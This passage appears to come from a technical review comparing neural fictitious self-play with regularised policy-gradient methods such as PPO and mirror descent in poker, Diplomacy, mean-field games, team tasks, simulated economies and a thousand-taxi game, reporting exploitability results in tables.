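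*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* later reproduced parts of both sets of results. After some retuning, NFSP in Leduc closely matched the best published curve for that implementation. In Kuhn poker, an even smaller game with one card per player, the policy-gradient methods reached about the same exploitability as in the original study, but at a different speed. They were very sensitive to how often the program updated its value estimates before each policy change. The reproduction confirms that the methods work, but not which is better, because it tested NFSP and the policy gradients in different games.

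### Seven thousand training runs

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, by Max Rudolph and colleagues (2025, revised for a conference in 2026), is the largest comparison so far. It tests their "policy gradient hypothesis" that, in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, properly tuned general-purpose policy-gradient methods do at least as well as methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or counterfactual regret minimisation. Double oracle is a relative of fictitious play that responds to an equilibrium among the past policies instead of to their average.

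Earlier studies mostly measured exploitability in Leduc poker, which has only 936 information states. Rudolph and colleagues wrote a program that calculates exploitability exactly, in under two minutes, for five games with millions of information states. One is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are versions of noughts and crosses and of Hex (a game about connecting opposite sides of a board) in which players can't see each other's moves. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn.

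The study included seven algorithms. NFSP represented fictitious play, PSRO represented double oracle, and ESCHER represented counterfactual regret minimisation. PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent were the general-purpose policy-gradient methods. The seventh, R-NaD, is a more specialised policy-gradient method that had mastered the board game Stratego.

Training took place in two stages. The first applied the search described earlier for NFSP to all seven algorithms, with 50 settings for each algorithm and game and three runs per setting, for a total of 5,250 runs. The second ran each algorithm's best five settings in each game ten more times, adding 1,750 runs. The new runs matter because the best of 50 settings may have scored well partly by luck.

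The three general-purpose methods did best and were about equal. NFSP and R-NaD approached or matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did well only occasionally, and ESCHER never did. NFSP also did poorly in direct matches against the policy-gradient agents.

One reason may be that fictitious play itself is slow in most of these games. The study also ran exact versions of the older methods, without neural networks. Here is their exploitability after 512 rounds:

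| Game | Information states | Fictitious play | Counterfactual regret minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.193 | 0.030 |
| Phantom noughts and crosses | 6.0 million | 0.102 | 0.011 |
| Abrupt phantom noughts and crosses | 23.3 million | 0.287 | 0.016 |

Dark Hex is an exception because the first player has a fixed plan that always wins, so neither player needs to randomise. In the other three games, fictitious play was about 6 to 18 times as exploitable as counterfactual regret minimisation, even with exact best responses and averages, both of which NFSP has to approximate.

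#### Was NFSP tuned fairly?

Rudolph and colleagues expected NFSP to lose and did the tuning themselves, so they published all their settings and results for others to check. They also confirmed that their version of NFSP matched the original code in Leduc poker. Still, some of their choices may have put NFSP at a disadvantage.

The search for NFSP's settings started from defaults in an example for Leduc poker, a game thousands of times smaller. The most important setting for the policy-gradient methods came from earlier work on magnetic mirror descent, which had already used two of the five games.

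The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to a network, may also have been a problem. The study used the Adam optimiser for every algorithm, with a default learning rate of 0.01 for NFSP and 0.00025 for PPO. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* had used 0.01 for NFSP with plain gradient descent, but Adam usually needs smaller rates. If the search multiplied NFSP's default by between 1/8 and 8, as it did with most settings, the lowest rate it tried was 0.00125, five times PPO's default.

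It's also unclear how the search varied η. If it multiplied the default of 0.1 in the same way, the values ranged from 0.0125 to 0.8. But for some parameters that can't exceed 1, the search raised the default to a power instead. If it did this for η, two of the seven possible values were 0.0001 and 0.00000001. In a run of 10 million steps, the first would give the average-policy network about 1,000 examples and the second almost none. Choosing the best five of 50 settings would remove such failures, but NFSP would have had fewer useful settings to choose from.

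Every run stopped after 10 million steps, although early tests suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving. The study also tested only the original NFSP, not its later variants. Rudolph and colleagues mention both limits and don't regard the hypothesis as proved. But NFSP's defenders would still have to show that better settings close the gap in games of this size, and good results in a smaller game like Leduc poker wouldn't show that.

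### How a policy can settle without an average

Fictitious play stops players from chasing each other by making them respond to averages that change more and more slowly. Regularisation, an extra term in the training objective that discourages extreme policies, can have a similar effect. Magnetic mirror descent chooses each new policy to maximise

expected value − τ × (distance from a reference policy) − (1/λ) × (distance from the current policy)

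The reference policy, or "magnet", usually gives every action the same probability. The distances are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. A larger τ pulls the policy more strongly towards the magnet, and a smaller λ makes each step shorter. PPO works similarly, because it also limits each update and usually includes an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness and so pulls the policy towards equal probabilities.

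In an example based on ordinary matching pennies, player 1 raises its share of heads each round by a tenth of the amount by which player 2's share exceeds one half, and player 2 lowers its own share by a tenth of player 1's excess. The shares circle the equilibrium and slowly drift outwards, and their distance from it grows by 64% over 100 rounds. If each player also moves 2% of the way back to one half in every round, the shares spiral inwards, and the distance falls by 78% over 100 rounds. The latest policies themselves approach the equilibrium, so the players need neither a reservoir nor a second network.

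The entropy bonus pulls the policies away from the equilibrium if the equilibrium isn't at equal probabilities. In the uneven version of matching pennies, the policies settle at an exploitability of about 0.23 with τ = 1 and about 0.03 with τ = 0.1. A smaller τ gives a more accurate result but less protection against cycling, so many programs start with a large τ and reduce it during training.

Too little entropy regularisation probably explains why earlier policy-gradient baselines looked so weak. Rudolph and colleagues found that entropy bonuses between 0.05 and 0.2 worked best on average, while the defaults in seven popular libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Those defaults are meant for single agents, which need randomness mainly for exploration. Anyone who compared NFSP with PPO using one of these libraries' default settings was testing PPO with almost no regularisation.

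Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, proved that a policy-gradient method can approach an equilibrium of the regularised game in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. "Best-iterate" means that at least one of the policies produced during training comes close to the equilibrium, though not necessarily the last one. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, point out that there is still no general convergence theorem for PPO with neural networks. NFSP also lacks one, since the theorems for fictitious play don't cover it when η is fixed.

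### Follow-ups in 2026

Later work has mostly built on the policy-gradient result. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) builds on two regularised versions of PPO, and *NashDreamer* (2026) uses the program that computes exact exploitability.

Fan and Farina tested more carefully tuned policy-gradient methods on three of the five games, and these did better than the 2025 study had reported, so the earlier results didn't show the best that such methods can do. Their own version of PPO, which reduces one source of noise, cut exploitability by at least another 15%. PPO judges an action partly by what happened later in the game, which depends on the random actions that followed. The resulting noise is worse in games than in single-agent problems because players at a mixed equilibrium keep randomising, while a single agent randomises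 less as it learns. The new version averages over the possible later actions instead of relying on the ones that happened to occur.

They also trained it on two-player *no-limit* hold'em, where bets can be of almost any size. In a million hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program, it won an average of 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 19 thousandths. They don't consider this a decisive win. The agent used no search during play, and training took about 63 hours on four graphics cards. The rules and the opponent differ from those in NFSP's hold'em test, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

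Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, brought back a form of averaging. Their version of PPO is pulled towards a moving average of its own network's parameters instead of towards equal probabilities. They tested it in small games and in harder versions where a player has to walk across a grid to the square for the action it wants. A player who doesn't get there in time forfeits, which is worse than losing normally. These are the average exploitabilities over 24 runs:

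| Game | Pull towards equal probabilities (better of two schedules) | Pull towards the moving average: latest policy | Pull towards the moving average: averaged policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Goofspiel, a bidding game | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors on a grid | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
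| Goofspiel on a grid | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| Kuhn poker on a grid | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

On the grid, most sequences of steps lead to a forfeit, and a pull towards equal probabilities keeps making them more likely. The moving average drops these sequences once the agent has learned to avoid them. The averaged policy was often less exploitable than the latest one, so keeping an average can still help. But this average is much simpler than NFSP's. It needs no second learner or record of past actions, and it gradually reduces the weight of old policies instead of weighting them all equally.

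Neither Fan and Farina nor Maidment and colleagues reran NFSP, so the evidence comparing it with policy gradients still comes mainly from the 2025 study.

### From zero-sum to general-sum games

Part of the argument for regularisation holds whatever the payoffs are. Suppose all players in a one-step game use an entropy bonus of strength τ, and their policies settle where nobody can improve the sum of payoff and bonus. A player who deviates can then gain at most the value of the randomness it gives up. With m actions, this is at most

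τ × log m

For τ = 0.1 and three actions, the limit is about 0.11. So if regularised learners settle, they settle near a Nash equilibrium, including in general-sum games. The same is true of fictitious play when its averages converge. Liu and colleagues prove that a policy-gradient method reaches such a point, but their proof covers only two-player zero-sum games. Fictitious play has been proven to converge in potential games with any number of players.

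In general-sum games, it also matters which equilibrium the players reach. The two drivers choosing between two roads each earn 1 if they choose different roads. With an entropy bonus above 0.5, they can settle only on tossing a coin, which earns them 0.5 each on average. With a bonus of 0.1, small random differences grow until the drivers almost always choose different roads and earn nearly 1 each. In this game, independent policy-gradient learners with a modest bonus could earn nearly twice as much as fictitious self-play agents whose averages stay at one half. This advantage isn't certain, because random differences can also lead the fictitious self-play agents to choose different roads.

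The experiments don't show how NFSP would compare with a well-regularised policy-gradient method. Lanctot and colleagues used general-sum grid games, but they didn't test NFSP or measure deviation gains in them. The routing-game experiment did both, but its independent learners used Q-learning.

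## Comparison with pure reinforcement learning in larger groups

Few convergence theorems cover games with more than two learners, so experiments matter more here. The experiments use "reinforcement learning alone" to mean different things. In some, every agent has its own network, while in others hundreds of agents share one. Sharing a network means learning takes much less computation, but it also changes the problem, because agents that share a policy and face the same situation can act differently only by chance.

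### Seven-player Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. Thirty-four provinces are supply centres, and a player wins by holding more than half of them. All players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. Every unit has the same strength, so two units that try to enter the same province block each other unless a third unit supports one of them. Players can also support each other's units. They normally negotiate before each turn, but *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) trained agents for a version that allows no communication.

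In the Diplomacy tests, a winner scores 1, and if time runs out, the surviving players split the point equally. The scores always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. But Robinson's theorem covers only two-player games, and in Diplomacy any two players can gain by helping each other against the other five.

The seven players together have between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders in a turn, far too many for an exact best response. Anthony and colleagues use an approximation called a sampled best response:

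1. Draw two sets of orders for the six opponents from the policies the player is responding to.
2. Draw 16 possible sets of orders for the player.
3. For each of the 16, work out the next position against both sets of opposing orders, and let a neural network estimate the player's expected score there.
4. Choose the orders with the highest average.

This looks only one turn ahead and relies on the network's estimate for the rest of the game. Training starts from a network that imitates human players. In each iteration, the agents play games using sampled best responses, and the network then learns to predict the orders they chose and the games' results.

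The study compared three versions of this procedure. In one, iterated best response, players respond to the latest network. This is ordinary self-play, so it shows what the procedure achieves without fictitious play.

FPPI-1 (fictitious play policy iteration) resembles NFSP. Its network learns the average of all best responses so far, and players respond to that network. To get the right mixture of examples, the program picks a past iteration at random at the start of each training game and recreates that iteration's best response from saved networks.

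FPPI-2 is closer to keeping a pool of past policies. Its network imitates only the newest best response, but the program draws the opponents' orders from randomly chosen saved networks. All six opponents in a set use the same saved network, which preserves correlations between their moves. The tow-truck operator in the earlier example chose badly because separate averages left out such a correlation.

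For comparison, the tests included DipNet, an older agent that imitates human players, and a version of DipNet with further training by A2C. These are the scores, in per cent, of one agent playing against six agents of another kind:

| One agent | Six DipNet | Six A2C | Six FPPI-1 | Six iterated best response | Six FPPI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 14.2 | 8.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| A2C | 15.1 | 14.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
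| FPPI-1 | 26.4 | 28.0 | 14.4 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| Iterated best response | 20.7 | 30.5 | 20.3 | 12.9 | 10.9 |
| FPPI-2 | 19.4 | 32.5 | 22.4 | 13.8 | 12.7 |

An equal share would be 14.3%, and the margin of error is half a percentage point. All three new methods did far better than A2C. Anthony and colleagues also trained their own A2C agent, which improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. At its best, it scored only 18.7% against six copies of the network it started from.

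FPPI-2 did best against the other trained agents. The paper says that it did best against every opponent, but in the paper's table, FPPI-2 came last of the three against DipNet. DipNet is the closest substitute for human opponents in these tests, so FPPI-2 may not be the best choice for playing against people.

#### What averaging contributed

FPPI-2's lead over iterated best response is small, and a larger set of runs suggests that fictitious play had little to do with it. Anthony and colleagues trained 15 versions in all, with five ways of drawing the player's possible orders and three combinations of opponents and value estimates. They tested each version against a mixture of the final agents from all 15. Here are the scores, averaged over the five ways of drawing orders:

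| Opponents in training | Network that estimates the player's score | Score against the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Latest network | Latest | 14.3% |
| Random past networks | Latest | 14.5% |
| Random past networks | Random past networks | 9.9% |

Agents scored practically the same on average whether they trained against the latest opponents or past ones, but using old value estimates lowered the score by about a third. FPPI-1 uses these old estimates to recreate past best responses, which probably explains much of its weakness. Its average strategy also includes responses from early in training, when the agents were still weak.

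The deviation tests don't favour fictitious play either. Anthony and colleagues froze a final network from each method, gave six seats to copies of it and let an exploiter play the seventh. The exploiter used a more thorough sampled best response, with 256 possible sets of orders instead of 16. In one test, it estimated positions with the same independently trained network for all three methods. In the other, it used the frozen agent's own value estimates. The table gives the exploiter's score in percentage points above an equal share, when it had four samples of the opponents' orders for each decision:

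| Frozen agent | Common value network | Agent's own value network |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated best response | 12.9 | 34.1 |
| FPPI-1 | 26.2 | 36.4 |
| FPPI-2 | 14.0 | 41.1 |

All three are highly exploitable. Against FPPI-2, the exploiter took about 55% of the points instead of 14%. These estimates are lower bounds from only one training run per method, but they provide no evidence that fictitious play made the agents harder to exploit.

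For FPPI-2, this may be because the test used only the final network. That network imitates the latest best response, while the average policy would be a mixture of all the saved networks. FPPI-1's network approximates the average, but it was clearly the most exploitable of the three in the test with a common value network.

#### Why ordinary self-play didn't cycle

Nearly every network saved during iterated best response beat all its predecessors, although the method might have been expected to cycle, as it does in matching pennies. A smaller experiment with the game Colonel Blotto suggests a reason. In this game, each player divides a number of coins between several fields. The player with the most coins on a field wins it, and whoever wins the most fields wins the game. With two players and three fields, any fixed division loses to one that takes two coins from one field and adds one to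 each of the others.

With exact best responses, iterated best response made no progress in this game, while fictitious play steadily approached equilibrium. The results with three players looked similar. But iterated best response did much better with sampled best responses. Its best versions came about as close to equilibrium as fictitious play in two of the three games with three, four and five players.

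Because the best response is computed by sampling, the program may choose different orders when it repeats the calculation in the same position. A network that learns from many such choices therefore already learns a mixed policy. Sampling thus provides some of the mixing that averaging provides in fictitious play, much as an entropy bonus does in policy gradient methods.

Anthony and colleagues also proved that, with any number of players, continuous-time fictitious play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. The proof doesn't carry over to ordinary fictitious play, as the example of the two drivers who collide every day shows.

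They consider poker a milder test of many-player learning than Diplomacy because poker players often fold until only two remain and the rules forbid them to work together. A program beat human experts at many-player no-limit hold'em in 2019, but it relied on expert simplifications of the game and extra calculation near the end of a hand, not on fictitious self-play. The three-player Leduc experiments of Lanctot and colleagues compared NFSP with other methods that respond to mixtures of past policies, so they provide little evidence about how NFSP compares with independent learning.

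### Mean-field games

In a very large population, one agent has almost no effect on the others. A mean-field game takes this to the limit by assuming infinitely many identical agents. Each agent's reward depends on its own state and action and on μ, the share of the population in each state.

This reduces a game with a huge number of players to two objects, a policy π for a typical agent and the movement of the crowd over time. They form an equilibrium if π is a best response to the crowd, and the crowd moves as it would if everybody followed π. Write J(π′, μ) for the total reward of one agent that follows π′ in a crowd μ, and μ(π) for the crowd that results when everybody follows π. Then

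exploitability(π) = max over π′ of J(π′, μ(π)) − J(π, μ(π))

This is one agent's deviation gain, which is also the average because all agents are identical. The crowd stays the same when the agent deviates because a single agent is infinitely small.

#### Training the averaged network

Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games*, adapted NFSP to this setting. Each iteration has four steps:

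1. Let the whole population follow the average-policy network, and record how the crowd moves.
2. Train a best response to this crowd with deep Q-learning.
3. Play the best response, and add its states and actions to a reservoir.
4. Train the average-policy network on the reservoir, with the same cross-entropy loss as in NFSP.

The two learners take turns training, so unlike NFSP, this method has no mixing probability to set. While the best-response learner trains, the crowd follows only the average policy, which stays fixed, so the learner's task is an ordinary single-agent problem. One pair of networks represents the whole population, and the computation needed for training doesn't depend on the population's size.

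#### Mirror descent

The same paper introduces a second method, based on online mirror descent. It keeps a running score for every action in every state. After each iteration, it estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a and then continuing with the *current* policy, and updates

score(s, a) ← score(s, a) + λ × Q(s, a)

The new policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(score). This is equivalent to maximising the expected value minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy, as in the previous section's magnetic mirror descent but without the magnet.

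With neural networks, the sum is awkward to compute. Adding up a thousand past Q-functions directly would mean keeping a thousand networks. The current policy already contains the sum, however, because the logarithm of an action's probability equals its score, apart from a constant that is the same for all actions in that state. A single network can therefore learn

Q(s, a) + (1/λ) × log π(s, a)

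where π is the current policy. This is enough to compute the next policy, with no reservoir and no saved networks. In practice, the logarithm of a very unlikely action can become a huge negative number, so the program shrinks this term slightly. The change has the same effect as a small entropy bonus.

#### Results in five games

The experiments covered five games:

| Game | Possible positions or states | Steps | What the agents want |
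|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 2 (healthy or infected) | 50 | To avoid infection without isolating |
| Staying together | 100 on a line | 10 | To stay near the average position |
| Four rooms | 10-by-10 grid | 40 | To avoid crowds |
| Maze | 20-by-20 grid | 100 | To reach a target and avoid crowds |
| Chase | 5-by-5 grid, three populations | 10 | To catch one population and escape another |

Laurière and colleagues compared their two methods with three that keep no average or sum. The first responds to the latest crowd, like iterated best response. The second repeatedly updates the current policy to choose the actions with the highest value. The third responds to the latest crowd with some randomness, staying close to a fixed reference policy. The researchers tuned every method and computed exploitability exactly, so the results aren't just lower bounds.

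In the epidemic game, exploitability fell during training with fictitious play and mirror descent, but not with any of the three baselines. Both methods also beat the baselines in three other games (staying together, four rooms and chase). In the maze, the paper claims this only for mirror descent. Mirror descent converged faster than fictitious play in all five games.

The likely reason is step size, an explanation that Laurière and colleagues offer as an intuition. Suppose a policy gives two actions equal probability, and one of them is now better by 0.2. With λ = 1, mirror descent raises the better action's probability to 0.55 in a single update, however long training has lasted. Fictitious play raises it only from 0.5 to 0.5005 in round 1,000.

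Large steps can also cause cycling, as in the earlier example of gradient learners in matching pennies. But in several of these games, places become less attractive as they fill up, which helps both methods. Fictitious play and continuous-time mirror descent provably converge in a class of mean-field games with this property.

These results support using past play in some form, since the methods without memory did worse. They don't show that an average policy is necessary, and they don't cover many agents learning separately.

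### Teams with rare rewards

Separate agents do appear in the team experiments of Kumar and Varakantham, although they share their networks. The paper tested its version of NFSP with self-imitation, the extra training on the team's best episodes described earlier, on three tasks, each with an easier and a harder version:

- In box pushing, five agents push four boxes to their goals. In the easier version one agent can push a box, and in the harder version it takes two.
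- In firefighting, ten fire engines put out fires. Two engines succeed with probability 0.9 and three or more always do. In the harder version, a fire can grow at every step with probability 0.2. Two engines then succeed with probability 0.75, three with 0.9, and four or more always do.
- In search and rescue, five ambulances and five fire engines work together. The easier version needs one of each at a site. In the harder version, a rescue can become more difficult with probability 0.2 per step, after which it needs two of each.

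All six used a 4-by-4 grid, and the harder versions of the last two also ran on a 6-by-6 grid. The measure was the team's total reward.

The four baselines were plain NFSP, COMA, COMA with self-imitation, and a simpler actor-critic method with self-imitation. COMA is a policy-gradient method with a central critic that compares each agent's action with the alternatives it had. An actor-critic method is a policy-gradient method that also learns to estimate future rewards.

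NFSP with self-imitation did better than plain NFSP and COMA in all six cases. COMA learned good policies for box pushing, the easiest task, but the two best methods on that task were NFSP with self-imitation and the simpler actor-critic with self-imitation. So plain NFSP did worse there than actor-critic with self-imitation, a reinforcement learning method without fictitious play. COMA also took one to two weeks to train, compared with one to two days for the new method.

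The fairest test of fictitious play itself is to compare the two methods that use self-imitation. NFSP with self-imitation matched or beat the simpler actor-critic on every task, and it earned about five times as much reward in the harder search and rescue task. This is good evidence that NFSP can be a useful basis for training teams, though the result may depend on the settings. Kumar and Varakantham tuned these roughly on box pushing and reused them for the other tasks, and the simpler actor-critic did worst relative to NFSP on a task they hadn't tuned it for.

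The experiments don't measure deviation gains, but that matters less here than in the routing game with 200 agents. These agents are supposed to work as a team, so the goal is a high total reward.

### Simulated economies

The strongest argument for using reinforcement learning alone comes from larger general-sum games. In *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Curry, Trott and colleagues (2022) simulated an economy with 100 consumers, 10 firms and a government. Consumers choose where to work, how many hours to work and what to buy. Firms set wages and prices. The government taxes wages and profits and shares the revenue equally among the consumers.

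The consumers, firms and government all learned by PPO. Consumers shared one network, firms shared another and the government had its own, with each individual's characteristics as inputs. When all three learned from the start, training often collapsed. For example, a firm that tries very high prices early on can drive away its customers. It then sells nothing and has no reason to hire, and consumers have no reason to work.

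Curry and colleagues avoided most of these collapses by training in stages. Consumers learned first, with wages and prices fixed. Wages and prices then varied randomly over a growing range, so that consumers could adapt before the firms started to learn. The government joined last, in the same way. Each group began with an entropy bonus of 0.5, which fell gradually to 0.1. The final value is within the range that worked best in the study by Rudolph and colleagues.

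To test the result, they retrained one group at a time while the other two stayed fixed. Over ten runs, the gains were at most:

| Group | Largest gain | Gain in most runs |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 3% | below 0.2% |
| Firms | 10% | below 5% |
| Government | 1% | below 0.1% |

The percentages are relative to how much the group's reward rose during training. If training raised the firms' reward by 100, retraining added less than 10. The same test midway through training found much larger gains, so the test can detect policies that are far from equilibrium.

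The small gains are encouraging, but they come from all 100 consumers deviating together, not from one deviating alone, because the consumers share a network and retraining it changes everyone's behaviour. Under the economy's rationing rule, if demand exceeds supply, every consumer gets the same fraction of what they asked for. Suppose a firm has 100 units in stock and each consumer asks for one. A single consumer who asks for two gets 1.98, but if all 100 ask for two, each still gets one. Retraining the whole group would show no gain, although any individual could nearly double their share.

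The test also used the same kind of learner as the original training, which may miss the same opportunities.

In a version of the economy without exports, training mostly ended with very low wages, little work and little to buy. These results also passed the test.

Curry and colleagues didn't try fictitious play. In *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents*, Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch (2024) compared independent learning with PSRO in an economy with households, firms, a central bank and a government. PSRO, the relative of fictitious play from the previous section, trains one agent at a time while holding the others' mixtures of past policies fixed.

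PSRO's policies had lower total regret, meaning the agents had less to gain by switching. But in this test, an agent could switch only to the policy that the other method had found, so the result only compares the two sets of policies with each other. Either set could still be far from equilibrium, because a newly trained best response might earn more. PSRO's households also worked more hours at the firms where they had better skills.

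### A thousand taxis

In *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yardim and He (2024) built a game in which 1,000 taxis start in the same cell between two zones of a city. Each taxi earns money by delivering customers within a zone. Crowded cells cause traffic jams, where a taxi fails to move with a probability of up to 70%. The taxis differ slightly in how much they earn in each zone and how much they add to the traffic. They have to split up, because they would block each other if they all went to the same zone.

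When all taxis share one policy, they can do this only by randomising. PPO learned such a mixed strategy, but it needed a small entropy bonus (0.006). Without the bonus, the policy quickly became deterministic, so taxis in the same position all made the same choice.

Tossing a coin worked badly for the two drivers in the earlier example, but it works much better in a large group. If 1,000 taxis each toss a coin to choose between two zones, the number in one zone will typically be within about 16 of 500, which is almost as even as a planned split.

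Yardim and He also tried giving the shared network each taxi's number, in two different forms, and training 1,000 separate networks. The shared policy without numbers learned fastest and had the highest average reward across taxis. The separate networks had the lowest, and took more than 20 times as long to train as the shared policy. Average reward doesn't show how much a single taxi could gain by deviating. PPO learned a mixed strategy, but its proportions may not have been those of an equilibrium.

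Two other games in the paper did have deviation tests. One is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which 2,000 players have different rewards and lose points when many others choose the same action. The other is an epidemic among 1,000 people who differ in how easily they catch the disease, how fast they recover and how much they dislike isolation. The learner used a form of mirror descent with an entropy bonus. Exploitability fell quickly to a low level in both games when all agents shared one policy, but the same method had difficulty converging when each agent had a separate policy.

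For the shared policy, there is also a theorem. Let N be the number of agents, α a limit on how much their effects on the next state differ from the average, and β the same limit for their rewards. An equilibrium of the corresponding mean-field game is then an ε-Nash equilibrium of the real game, with ε of order

1/√N + α + β

The error is smaller when the population is larger and more uniform. The constants also depend on the length of the game and, in the worst case, grow exponentially with it. In the experiments, α and β were at most about 0.1. In the epidemic game, exploitability stayed low for smaller values and began to rise at around 0.1.

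A convergence proof for the learning method itself covers games where rewards fall as more agents choose the same thing and where the crowd doesn't affect how agents move between states. The proof is for the average of the policies over training, so this alternative to fictitious play also involves averaging.

These experiments did not include fictitious play or NFSP. They show that reinforcement learning alone can work for thousands of similar agents if it includes some regularisation and a shared policy. They are also evidence against giving every agent its own independent learner, as NFSP does in its original form and the routing game's baseline did.

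### The studies side by side

| Study | Game and agents | Methods compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony and colleagues | Diplomacy, 7 players | Two forms of fictitious play, iterated best response, A2C, imitation of humans | Scores in matches, lower bounds on exploitability | All three best-response methods far ahead of A2C; FPPI-2 slightly ahead of iterated best response in direct matches, but no harder to exploit |
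| Laurière and colleagues | Five mean-field games, infinitely many agents | Fictitious play with an averaged network, mirror descent, three methods without memory | Exact exploitability | Mirror descent fastest in all five; fictitious play ahead of the methods without memory in four |
| Kumar and Varakantham | Three team tasks, 5 or 10 agents | NFSP with and without self-imitation, COMA with and without it, actor-critic with self-imitation | Team's total reward | NFSP with self-imitation best or equal best; plain NFSP behind it in all six cases |
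| Curry and colleagues | Economy with 100 consumers, 10 firms and a government | PPO with and without training in stages | Gain from retraining a whole group | At most 3%, 10% and 1% with training in stages; frequent collapse without it |
| Dwarakanath and colleagues | Economy with four types of agent | PSRO, independent learning | Regret when switching to the other method's policy | Lower with PSRO |
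| Yardim and He | Taxi game, 1,000 agents | PPO with a shared policy, with agent numbers and with separate networks | Average reward | Shared policy best, separate networks worst |
| Yardim and He | Rock-paper-scissors with 2,000 agents, epidemic with 1,000 | Mirror descent with shared and with separate policies | Exploitability | Low with a shared policy; separate policies struggled to converge |
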